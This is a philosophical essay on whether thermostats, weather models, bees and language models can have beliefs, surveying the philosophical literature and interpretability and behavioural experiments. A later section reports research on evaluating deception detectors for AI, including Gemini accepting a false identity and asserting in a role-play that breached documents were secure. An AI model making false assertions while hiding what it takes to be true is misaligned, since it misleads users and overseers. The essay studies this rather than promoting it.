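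In one respect the weather model does well on this test. If it can represent rain in Paris and sunshine in Rome, it can also represent sunshine in Paris and rain in Rome. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a system of maps that can show a river north of a mountain can normally show the mountain north of the river. The departure board can show any time next to any destination, but it does nothing with these combinations, so it is doubtful that it exercises the kind of ability Evans had in mind. The weather model does use its combinations, since rain in Paris will affect what it calculates for the next hour. So a system can recombine its representations freely within a narrow subject and still seem to have no beliefs.

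### Evidence, stability and learning

The weather system responds to evidence better than most people do. It weights each measurement by the reliability of that kind of instrument, and it never ignores a reading because it is unwelcome. If responding to evidence were enough for belief, the system would clearly have beliefs.

The claim that belief requires responding to evidence is more controversial. A man may go on believing that his neighbours are spying on him, no matter what evidence he sees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that believing involves the capacity to update one's beliefs rationally. They could say that the man has this capacity but fear prevents him from using it. A departure board disconnected from the control office lacks the capacity altogether.

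Stability is an easier requirement to meet. If a passenger says that the train leaves at 17:05, says 17:25 a minute later, and then goes back to 17:05, all without learning anything new, we would hesitate to say that she believes either. A belief should last until there is a reason to change it. It should also show up in different situations, such as when she answers a question, packs her bag or tells her sister when to expect her. The departure board's "17:05" lasts all day, but its only effect is to light up some digits.

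Learning was one of Fred Dretske's conditions for belief. Weather models are a good test of this condition. People wrote the equations for traditional models, but Google DeepMind's GraphCast, described in 2023, is a neural network that learned to forecast from about four decades of past weather. If learning made the crucial difference, GraphCast would be much closer to having beliefs than a traditional model that produced the same forecasts, but it doesn't seem to be.

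Dretske could answer that this is the wrong kind of learning. When a dog learns to go to the platform at the sound of a bell, an internal state comes to control what the dog does because of what that state indicates. GraphCast's training made its forecasts more accurate without giving them control over anything. This is a fair answer, but it makes having a belief depend mostly on guiding action. It is also not obvious that beliefs have to be learned. If an exact duplicate of the passenger came into existence by chance, looked at the board and walked to the right platform, it would be natural to say that she believed her train was leaving from there. Dretske would have denied this, because her internal states would have no history to give them functions.

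### Thermostats

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", is the best-known of those who credit much simpler systems than these with beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a story by the philosopher John Searle, who asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that it was too hot, too cold, and just right. Searle told the story as his favourite example of an exaggerated claim about computers.

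McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that it is sometimes correct to say that a machine has beliefs, and sometimes necessary if we want to express what we know about its state. He seriously applied this to thermostats, although he admitted that he had chosen them partly to provoke. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting and off when it is a degree warmer. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it and one goal, that the room should be all right. He didn't ascribe any beliefs about whether the heating was on or about its own beliefs.

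Talking about a machine's beliefs can be useful even to someone who knows exactly how it works. McCarthy pointed out that we usually can't observe a program's current state, and that simulating it step by step may take far too long. Talking about beliefs can also help us find faults. When the upstairs of his house was too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. Neither thermostat was mistaken, and the cause turned out to be a stuck valve.

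McCarthy also proposed criteria for judging whether a set of beliefs is a good one to ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should include obvious consequences of one another, change sensibly as observations come in, and be as consistent as possible. They should help explain the machine's behaviour as a way of pursuing its goals. We should also ascribe no more beliefs than we need, so we ascribe none to stones. Complexity isn't a criterion. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but he found it harder to say what a car might believe.

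Daniel Dennett argued differently for a similar position. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. His test for belief is whether taking this stance reveals a pattern we would otherwise miss. In *True Believers* (1981), he considered the claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This would explain why the lectern doesn't move, but we could have predicted that without attributing beliefs or desires to it. He allowed that a thermostat is a believer of the most rudimentary sort, and thought that only a long series of small improvements separates it from us.

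Forecasters say that the European model thinks a storm will turn north and the American model thinks it won't. If a faulty buoy reports very low pressure, they may say that the model thinks there is a storm over the buoy, which helps them find the bad reading. By McCarthy's reasoning, the model has a false belief about the storm.

But McCarthy also said that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If someone says that the passenger thinks a storm will turn north, we can expect her to cancel her trip to the coast, warn her sister and be surprised if the storm goes south. If someone says the same of the model, we learn what its forecast is and perhaps something about how it produced it. McCarthy said in advance that he wouldn't try to answer people who insist that a machine must also do something else before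 we can credit it with mental qualities. By his own standard of legitimacy, however, it matters that the ascription, though useful, tells us less about the model than it would about a person.

### What a bee might believe

Peter Carruthers requires more for belief than McCarthy does, but argues that honeybees meet his requirements. In "On Being Simple Minded" (2004) and *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), he holds that a creature has a simple mind if it has distinct states for information and for goals, and these states interact to produce behaviour because of what they represent.

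A foraging bee keeps track of the direction and distance it has flown from the hive, so it can fly straight home even after a winding route out. In the hive, it may perform a waggle dance. The angle of the dance shows the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the length of each waggle shows its distance. Other bees can then fly to the food. So information about one location can guide a flight out, a flight home or a dance, depending on what the bee is trying to do. Bees also have different goals at different times. When a hive overheats, some of them collect water instead of nectar. Carruthers concludes that the information is a belief and the goal is a desire.

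Some of the evidence concerns what bees do when an expectation fails. In 2005, Randolf Menzel and colleagues reported using radar to track bees they had caught and released somewhere else. The bees first flew in the direction that would have been right if nobody had moved them. When that didn't get them home, they searched. Then many flew directly to the hive, and some flew to the feeding place first and then to the hive. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees have something like a map, which they can use to choose between destinations.

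Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner replied in 2011 with a computer model that stores separate memories of routes and landmarks but has no map. They argued that these memories are enough to explain the bees' flights. If they are right, a bee might be switching between several routines, each with its own stored directions. That would make the bee more like the plover than Carruthers thinks, though it would still need some way to choose which routine to follow.

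A later test did not reproduce another famous result, which would have been impressive evidence that bees draw inferences. James Gould had reported that bees ignored a dance for food in the middle of a lake, as if they had compared the message with what they knew and found it implausible. In 2008, Margaret Wray and colleagues found that bees followed dances for food on a lake about as readily as dances for food on land.

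Another objection is that a bee's information serves too few purposes. A bee can represent nectar to the north or water to the south, but nobody supposes it can combine every idea it has with every other, as Evans's constraint requires. Carruthers answered in a 2009 paper that the constraint is too strong. He argued that a thinker must be able to recombine some of its concepts, but can have concepts without being able to combine them all. The weather model shows that passing the constraint within a narrow subject isn't enough for belief, but it leaves open whether a system must meet the full constraint to have beliefs.

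Bees may also be more flexible than this objection suggests. *Animal Minds* describes an experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues in which bees learned to choose the corridor that had the same colour as the entrance. When the researchers replaced the colours with smells, the bees chose the corridor with the same smell. Bees that had learned to choose the different colour went on to choose the different smell. *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, treats similar findings in bees as tentative evidence of abstract representation. Its criteria for belief in other species are whether their representations are structured like language, and whether the animals form, store and update them much as people do. A species may meet only some of these criteria, so the abstract concludes that there is no sharp line between species that have beliefs and species that don't.

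Starzak and Newen disagree with Carruthers on a related point. He thinks information is either fully separate from motivation or not, and he attributes differences in flexibility between animals to differences in working memory. They find it more plausible that evolution separated information from motivation gradually. On their view, we should ask how much like beliefs a bee's states are, rather than whether bees have beliefs.

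### Behaviour, experience and inner design

Carruthers and his critics argue about what goes on inside a bee. Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the bee's inner workings matter only because of what they lead it to do and experience. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, feel and think in certain ways. Something in her brain explains these tendencies, but a person with a very different brain and all the same tendencies would be just as extraverted.

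On this liberal kind of dispositionalism, the passenger's belief about the train consists of tendencies to act, to have experiences such as surprise, and to form further thoughts. Each tendency holds only if nothing interferes with it, and no complete list of them exists.

Schwitzgebel's main argument is about what we want the word "belief" for. Suppose Trina believes that the train is late, and Jordan has exactly the same tendencies but a different kind of internal mechanism. If we refused to say that Jordan believed it, we would soon want a word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than "belief", and we would use it for most purposes, because we rarely know what mechanism anyone has inside.

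Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) reject this approach. They hold that believing is a relation to a structured representation in the mind, and that psychology can discover that relation by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. On their view, two people with the same tendencies could be in different states, just as two liquids may look and taste the same but have different chemical compositions. Schwitzgebel replies that such research is about how humans, or perhaps mammals, manage to believe things. It may not apply to an alien that discusses train times with us.

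On Schwitzgebel's view, the weather model clearly doesn't have beliefs. It has almost none of the tendencies in question, and it would have no more of them if its inner workings turned out to resemble ours. A capable robot is a less clear case. Suppose a nurse's assistant robot goes straight to the drawer where it left a patient's pills. If someone has moved them, it searches, asks who took them, and doesn't offer the patient an empty hand. The robot would have what Schwitzgebel calls a "belief*", a state that involves the right behaviour and the right further states, whether or not there is any experience. He expects people to find the asterisk hard to pronounce and end up just saying "belief". For now, though, he thinks something with no experiences at all could at best be an in-between case of a believer.

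### A predictor that wants nothing

Many philosophers have thought that beliefs and desires need each other. On this view, a belief is a state that leads an agent to act in ways that would satisfy its desires if the belief were true. The passenger's belief that the train leaves from platform 2 sends her to platform 2 because she wants to catch it. This suggests a short argument against the weather model:

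1. Nothing has beliefs unless it has desires with which they could combine to guide action.
2. A pure predictor has no desires.
3. So a pure predictor has no beliefs.

The argument would apply to any pure predictor, however accurate. It doesn't depend on whether the predictor can represent its own beliefs.

People who can't act can still have beliefs, but they aren't counterexamples to the argument's first premise. Suppose an accident leaves the passenger completely paralysed. If someone asks her whether the train has gone, she can't answer, but she will normally have the conscious thought that it has, as Stich says of a similar case. She is consistent with the premise because she also has desires, and her beliefs would guide her actions if she recovered.

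McCarthy raised a similar question about a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He wanted to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help someone repair it. His excuse was that we can think of it as part of a broken heating system. The weather model isn't broken, and nothing prevents it from acting. If an engineer connected it to an irrigation system, its forecasts would control the watering of fields, but a rain gauge's readings could do the same, and even a printed timetable could control a robot that was able to read it. A state isn't already a belief just because it could guide action if someone built an agent around it.

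Someone can have a belief about something she doesn't care about. Suppose a passenger notices that the train on the opposite platform is late, and it makes no difference to her. If a stranger offered her £10 to say whether it was on time, she would still know what to answer. Her belief is unconnected to her present desires, but she could use it to serve any desire she might come to have.

Galen Strawson imagined a more extreme case in *Mental Reality* (1994). His Weather Watchers are creatures rooted to the ground, whose kind has never been able to move. They see clouds, expect rain and hope for sunshine, but can do nothing about any of it. If we can make sense of them, belief doesn't require even a tendency to act. But they have desires, so the case as Strawson described it refutes only the part of the premise about guiding action.

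We could go further and imagine that a Weather Watcher stops hoping for anything. It sees dark clouds, thinks rain is coming, and is mildly surprised when the sky clears, but it doesn't mind either way. It seems such a creature could have beliefs. Someone who thinks belief requires desire could reply that we have overlooked a desire in the story, such as curiosity, since something must keep the creature's attention on the sky. Desire may sustain attention in every creature we know of, but it isn't obvious that it has to.

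So the argument from desire is not conclusive. But this doesn't help the weather model much, because the indifferent Weather Watcher's having beliefs is plausible because it sees, thinks and feels surprise. If we take these away and leave only the calculation of rain, we no longer have the intuition that something believes it will rain.

The difference between believing and supposing gives another reason to doubt that the model has beliefs. The passenger can suppose that the train is late without believing it. She may then work out what would follow, but she doesn't go off to the café. Forecasters can likewise run the model with a warmer ocean than the real one, and it calculates the rain in the same way as it does for a real forecast. Anyone who says the model believes its forecast therefore has to explain why it doesn't also believe what it calculates for the imaginary ocean.

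The best argument for crediting a pure predictor with beliefs is based on how the forecasting system corrects itself. It keeps one estimate of the state of the atmosphere, corrects it against each new set of measurements and starts its next forecast from the result. It does none of this with the imaginary ocean. This difference sets the forecast apart from a supposition, so perhaps the estimate is what the system takes to be true.

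But forecasting centres run the same cycle of prediction and correction on measurements from decades ago, to reconstruct past weather. If keeping and correcting a picture is enough for belief, then a system processing the measurements for March 1987 believes that today's weather is as it was then. A defender could accept this, because a person who mistook an old recording for a live broadcast would also have false beliefs about today's weather. That person, however, would take an umbrella, tell somebody, or notice the sunshine outside and realise her mistake. For the forecasting system, there is no difference between being wrong about today and being right about 1987; only the people who use the results make that distinction.

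### "Belief" in theories of the predictive brain

According to a family of theories associated with Karl Friston and Andy Clark, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will soon receive from the senses and the body, and uses the errors to correct its predictions. Scientists who work on these theories say that the brain has "beliefs" about the causes of its signals, but their use of the word doesn't show that prediction and belief are the same thing.

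In these theories, a belief is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each of several possibilities. Neurons may encode it without the person knowing about it, and it can even contradict what she believes. When people look into the hollow side of a mask, they usually see a face that bulges towards them, even if they know that the mask is hollow. Suppose the visual system begins with a probability of 0.999 that a face bulges outwards, because nearly all faces do. Even if a hollow mask were ten times as likely as a bulging face to produce the light that reaches the eyes, the probability of a bulging face would only fall to 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 10), or about 0.99. In the technical sense, the viewer's visual system "believes" that the face bulges, even though she believes that it is hollow. Stich would call the state in her visual system subdoxastic.

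Sometimes the technical word "belief" also covers what we would ordinarily call a desire. In Friston's theory of active inference, a creature acts to make some of its predictions come true. A thirsty woman reaches for a glass partly because her brain has a strong prior "belief" that she will be drinking. In the ordinary sense, she wants water but needn't believe that she will get any. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argued in 2022 that models of active inference are compatible with the everyday distinction between beliefs and desires, if we don't read the technical word in its ordinary sense.

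Some theories hold that the brain does nothing but predict, and that its predictions also move the body, direct attention and help to keep the person alive. If these theories are true, prediction can do all these things in a suitable creature. But the fact that people have beliefs still wouldn't show that prediction is enough for belief in a system whose predictions do none of these things.

### The systems compared

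The table applies the conditions to a bee, a traditional weather model and the four systems at the station. The board has no track sensor, and the forecasting program is the original version, which only issues its 0.93. The last column is there because Stich, Smithies and Schwitzgebel all connect belief with conscious experience. Davidson would dispute more of the entries for the dog and the bee, since he denies that creatures without language have goals in the same sense as people.

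| System | Guides action together with goals | Open to many inferences | Responds to evidence | Stable | Learned | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure board | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Forecasting program | No | No | In part: it uses the day's data but never checks the result | Yes | Depends on how someone built it | No |
| Dog | Yes | Disputed: it can search elsewhere, but how much it can infer is unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
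| Passenger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bee | Disputed: Carruthers says yes, Starzak and Newen say this comes in degrees | Disputed: it can transfer a rule from colours to smells, but its range is narrow | Yes | Yes | Yes, for places and food | Disputed |
| Weather model | No | Disputed: many inferences, all about the weather | Yes | Yes | No, though GraphCast learned to forecast | No, on nearly every view |

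## Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the words "The 17:05 from Oxford was", it assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers feed it part of a document and adjust it to give the token that actually follows a slightly higher probability. To produce text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the words so far and runs the network again.

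Predicting what people write about a train is different from predicting whether it will be late. Suppose that 7 in every 100 trains on a certain line are late. Passengers post 20 complaints about each late train, or 140 in all, but only 10 posts in total about the 93 trains that were on time. After the words "My train was", a model trained on these posts should give "late" a probability of 140/150, or about 0.93. This would be an accurate prediction of what people post, even though the chance of a train being late is 0.07.

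A user can also ask a model how likely the 17:05 train is to arrive on time. If the model answers "93 per cent", the network has given the token "93" some probability, perhaps 0.4, of coming next in the text, while the finished sentence gives the train a 0.93 probability of arriving on time. That sentence is a prediction about the train, as "17:05" on a departure board is, but the model may have no more of a belief about the train than the board does.

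Developers train chatbots further to produce more of the answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate highly. A chatbot's output is then no longer simply a forecast of how a document would continue. But a high rating doesn't show that an answer is true, since people may rate a confident, wrong answer highly.

### Checking words against the world

Murray Shanahan gave a well-known argument that a bare language model has no beliefs in "Talking about Large Language Models", which he posted in 2022 and published in 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

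1. Nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can update them appropriately in the light of evidence from the world.
2. A bare language model receives only text and produces only probabilities for the next token, so it can't compare its words with what they describe.
3. So a bare language model has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to "Burundi" after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". In his view, this doesn't amount to knowing where Burundi is.

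Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to his related remark that such a model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. They think this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured ancestors of ours who left more descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so. Similarly, a network might come to represent how things are because this helps it predict text. If a story gives a train's departure time and journey length, a model that can work out the arrival time will predict the next sentence better.

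This answers the remark about sequence prediction well, but it doesn't address the premise about evidence. One could object to that premise that text is evidence. If a user writes that engineers have closed the line, a model will usually change its answer about the 17:05. The passenger probably learned from text where Burundi is, too. But she can also look at the track, and if the board is wrong she may find out. A bare model could never discover that all the text it received was consistently false.

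Shanahan's argument is about bare models. Many models now work inside systems that search the web, examine images and run other software, and the argument doesn't directly apply to those systems. But it suggests checking whether anything they find out can correct what they have said.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) discusses three current views. The first is that language models are mindless machines, and that token prediction or matrix multiplication explains everything they do. In reply, the article uses the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of description: what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that carries it out. A complete description at one level doesn't exclude descriptions at the others. For example, describing every neuron in the passenger's brain wouldn't rule out that she believes the train is coming.

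The second view treats what a chatbot says as the lines of a character. Shanahan and two colleagues recommended this approach in 2023, but they did not claim that chatbots do nothing more than play characters. The view explains why a chatbot may claim to have eaten breakfast. But an actor who plays a frightened passenger has real beliefs and intentions, and these explain the performance. If a language model has none, it is harder to explain why we can predict the character so well. One explanation is that the model recombines patterns of human behaviour from its training text. According to the article, this is plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but less so for current assistants, which keep a steady persona, take in new information and use tools.

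The article favours the third view, that models are minimal cognitive agents whose states resemble beliefs in some respects more than others. For example, these states may be available for many inferences but have no emotional weight and disappear when the conversation ends. The article sets aside whether the states are conscious or really about anything. Much of Shanahan's argument concerns whether they are about anything, so the third view needs evidence about what happens inside models.

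### Hidden positions

Some of that evidence first came from very small networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained networks on strings of symbols from processes they had specified. One process they use as an illustration produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which of the three positions the process is in.

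Suppose she sees 0 and then 1. The next digit must be the random one, so it has a 1/2 chance of being 0. If she sees 1 and then 0 instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, so the chance of a 0 is again 1/2. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only her probabilities for the next digit would lose this information.

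Shai and colleagues call the observer's probabilities for the hidden positions her "belief state". She updates them using Bayes' theorem, much as the forecasting program did with its probabilities for a late and a cancelled train. The researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol would also encode these probabilities.

They first used a process with three hidden states, for which the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted. The network represented each string as 64 numbers, called activations. The researchers used linear regression to find a plane through these activations in which the same fractal appeared. The fractal emerged gradually during training and collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which string.

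A second process had 36 belief states, many of which gave the same probabilities for the next symbol. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

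*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that the hidden process in this experiment determined an entire toy language, so the result may not carry over to models of natural language. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection. The researchers gave six ready-made models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families strings of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", without further training. The strings came from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which the researchers designed for the study.

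The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, the researchers could read the belief states from the activations with a linear decoder, with best R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. They then altered the part of the activations that the decoder had identified. Substituting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, while other interventions on the same part left them about as good as before. So the models seem to use this information to make their predictions.

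The strings of letters still come from artificial processes, although the models had learned from ordinary text. "Belief state" is a technical term for a probability distribution, as "belief" is in theories of the predictive brain. The state tracks something the model never observes, responds to evidence and affects the output, which is far more than a departure board does. But these experiments show only that the model uses the state to predict the next letter. Stich would ask whether the model could combine it with other information, for instance to answer a question in English about which position the process was in. If it couldn't, the state would be more like the one in a person's visual system that registers shifted dots.

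### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for when it is useful to call an internal representation a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the representation should be mostly correct about things on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "the train is late" as true, it should mark "the train is not late" as false.
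- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading it that works for cities also works for numbers and trains.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, in working out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy alone isn't enough for belief. In earlier work, they tested a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, which other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. When they added sentences containing "not", the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. It had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences.

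Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by altering the representation and observing how the model responds. In one imagined case, a model correctly represents that umbrellas keep people dry and recommends taking one in the rain. If researchers push that representation towards "false" and the model then recommends a newspaper, this suggests that the representation was guiding its advice.

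The belief states that Balcells and colleagues found are fairly accurate, and the tampering is evidence that the model uses them. But the researchers fitted a new decoder for each string, and the states concern only the positions of one hidden process, so the findings aren't evidence of uniformity, meaning a general way of representing what is true. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, as models seemed to represent truth differently in statements about cities and in the negations of those statements.

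None of the four criteria mentions a model's beliefs about its own beliefs, and none requires the model to have desires. Herrmann and Levinstein think true beliefs could explain why a model performs well even if it wants nothing. In 2024, they preferred to look inside models partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal their beliefs, and that offering a model a bet was pointless because it couldn't receive the money.

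### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) have since tried to infer beliefs from behaviour alone. They tested nine models: three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. Each model judged 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, it judged from a patient's details whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

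The researchers asked sixteen separate questions about each case. Three were about how likely something was, with one answered as a number, one on a five-point scale and one as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen were about decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve covered four decisions, each framed as a probability threshold for acting, as a bet, and as a statement of how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

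If *z* is the probability of the event, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when *z* × *r* is greater than 1 − *z*, or *z* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). The researchers used bets that won 19, 9, 4 or 2 points, which are worth taking above probabilities of 5, 10, 20 and 33.3 per cent respectively. A model that gives a patient a 15 per cent chance of having the disease should take the first two bets and decline the others. It should make the same choices when the question is about thresholds or mistakes.

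The formal test was whether a single number *z* for each case could predict all sixteen answers. For the decisions, the researchers assumed that

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where *P* is the probability that the model chooses to act. They required β to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes acting more likely. Suppose β is 2 and the model's choices are evenly split when *z* is 0.25. When *z* is 0.5, *P* is then 0.9. A larger β would make the model switch from one choice to the other more sharply.

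After fitting α and β for each question on one set of cases, the researchers inferred *z* for new cases from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions correctly ordered two cases with different answers 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models. Allowing two hidden numbers per case, or a more flexible curve, barely improved the predictions.

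The predictions also worked when the researchers fitted them on two of the three domains, or two of the three ways of presenting a decision, and tested them on the third. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation.

The models' stated probabilities predicted their choices well. For the best models, the answer to "what is the probability?" alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, though it had less for weaker models. Weaker models also often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold, but this difference mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

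On Dennett's account of belief, these results are strong evidence that the most capable models have beliefs, because attributing a degree of belief to them reveals a pattern in their behaviour that carries over to new questions. The results are also evidence against the suspicion that a model's answers have no consistent view behind them. But the forecasting program that ordered a bus would pass the test perfectly if someone programmed it to answer the sixteen questions, because one stored probability would determine all its choices. The test measures how consistently a system acts on a number, and most accounts of belief require more than that.

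The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering. A capable model could estimate a probability in writing each time and compare it with the stated threshold. That would be a sensible way to decide, but it would make the consistency less surprising. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Told that it is Qwen

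Those experiments varied the question but kept the information about each case the same. Changing the surrounding text can have much larger effects. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen, and ordinary questioning rarely changed its answer. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had a different effect. They suggest that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed about itself.

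When a language model accepts the name given in its instructions, it could be responding reasonably to evidence. It would be alarming if a person changed her mind about her own name that easily, because she has a lifetime of evidence about it. In a conversation, a model may have little more to go on than its training and the instructions it was given at the start.

Another of their examples looks more like role-play than a change of belief. The prompt cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, made clear that there had been a breach, and had the president ask whether everything was secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and keeping his face calm, as a novelist might. When the researchers followed prompts like this by telling the model it could stop role-playing, it nearly always identified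 itself as Gemini again. So "all documents are secure" may have been a line in a story, and we can't conclude that the model believed it or that it was lying.

Smith and colleagues explain why this problem is worse for models than for animals. If we know any two of a creature's goals, beliefs and actions, we can often work out the third. We know that the dog on the platform wants its owner, so its waiting is good evidence of what it expects. But we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. In a pure conversation, the model also only produces text, so no separate action could reveal that it didn't mean what it said.

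Smolin and Wilder found a milder instability without any role-play. They had two models reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If there is a belief here, it seems to belong partly to the conversation and not just to the trained network. The passenger may also reach a different opinion if she thinks something through again, but she would normally remember having thought about it before.

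### Knowing what one knows

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026), Kaiser and Enderby review experiments on what models can report about themselves. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2024 that a model could predict its own behaviour better than another model could after training on examples of that behaviour. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues found in 2025 that models could report quantitative features of how they made decisions, and that training made them better at it.

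A model may be able to predict its own answer by running part of the process that produces it, in which case it wouldn't need to represent anything as its belief. People can answer questions about their own beliefs in much the same way, as Shoemaker pointed out, but they can also think of the result as their opinion.

Christopher Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports by adapting the tests that let monkeys decline a question. In one of his games, a model could answer a question or pass it to a teammate. He found that recent models could make some use of how likely they were to be right, but this ability was limited and depended on the set-up. Carruthers's explanation of the monkeys' choices also works here, since a model could pass on a question just because it gave its best answer a low probability.

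Jack Lindsey, at Anthropic, tested something closer to introspection in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a model. He then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the injection and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and very rarely reported an injection when there hadn't been one.

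In another experiment, he put a word that didn't fit, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually answered that it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, it was more likely to answer that the word was intentional and give a reason for it. This suggests that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text of the conversation.

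A report that depends on an internal state is more impressive than one copied from human conversation. But a departure board with a fault sensor could also report a disturbance in its own circuits, and we could program it to display "I notice something strange". Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection test with open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but couldn't identify the concept, and they tended to guess common words such as "apple". Their detection was therefore closer to an error signal than to reading one's own thoughts. Even a model that correctly reports the concept of bread hasn't reported a belief, because the concept of bread isn't true or false.

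Language models produce many statements about their own minds that have nothing to do with introspection. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* gives the example of a version of Claude that ran a vending machine business in Anthropic's offices and wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. People often write about what they think, feel and intend, so a model trained on their text would produce similar statements whether or not they were true of the model.

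Kaiser and Enderby tested whether such remarks match what models take to be true. They asked models of up to 120 billion parameters dozens of questions about whether they were conscious, and trained classifiers to detect from activations which answer a model took to be true. To separate this from the answer the model was about to give, they trained the classifiers partly on models instructed to say "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth. The models answered that humans were conscious and that they themselves weren't, and the classifiers gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful. Kaiser and Enderby think their classifiers meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria fairly well, although coherence was only partial.

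Even if a classifier detects a belief, the model may not have a belief about itself in the full sense. The models gave similar answers about "you" and about language models in general. A model could have learned that language models aren't conscious and applied this to "you" without grasping that "you" meant itself. It would be like the passenger who looks at her own reflection and thinks "that woman believes the train is coming".

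### When the user is wrong

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2025 on a different ability, recognising that someone has a belief even when it is false. They gave 24 models 13,000 questions. Some of the questions tested this ability by having a user state a belief and then ask whether they held it, as in "I believe that the Moon is larger than the Earth. Do I believe that the Moon is larger than the Earth?" The correct answer is yes, because the question is about what the user believes, not about the Moon.

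Models did well at confirming that a user held a belief when the belief was true. When it was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 64.4 per cent, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90 to 14.4 per cent. The models often said that the belief was false instead of confirming that the user held it. They did much better when the false belief was someone else's. The newer models in the study were right about 95 per cent of the time about another person's false belief, but only 62.6 per cent of the time about the user's.

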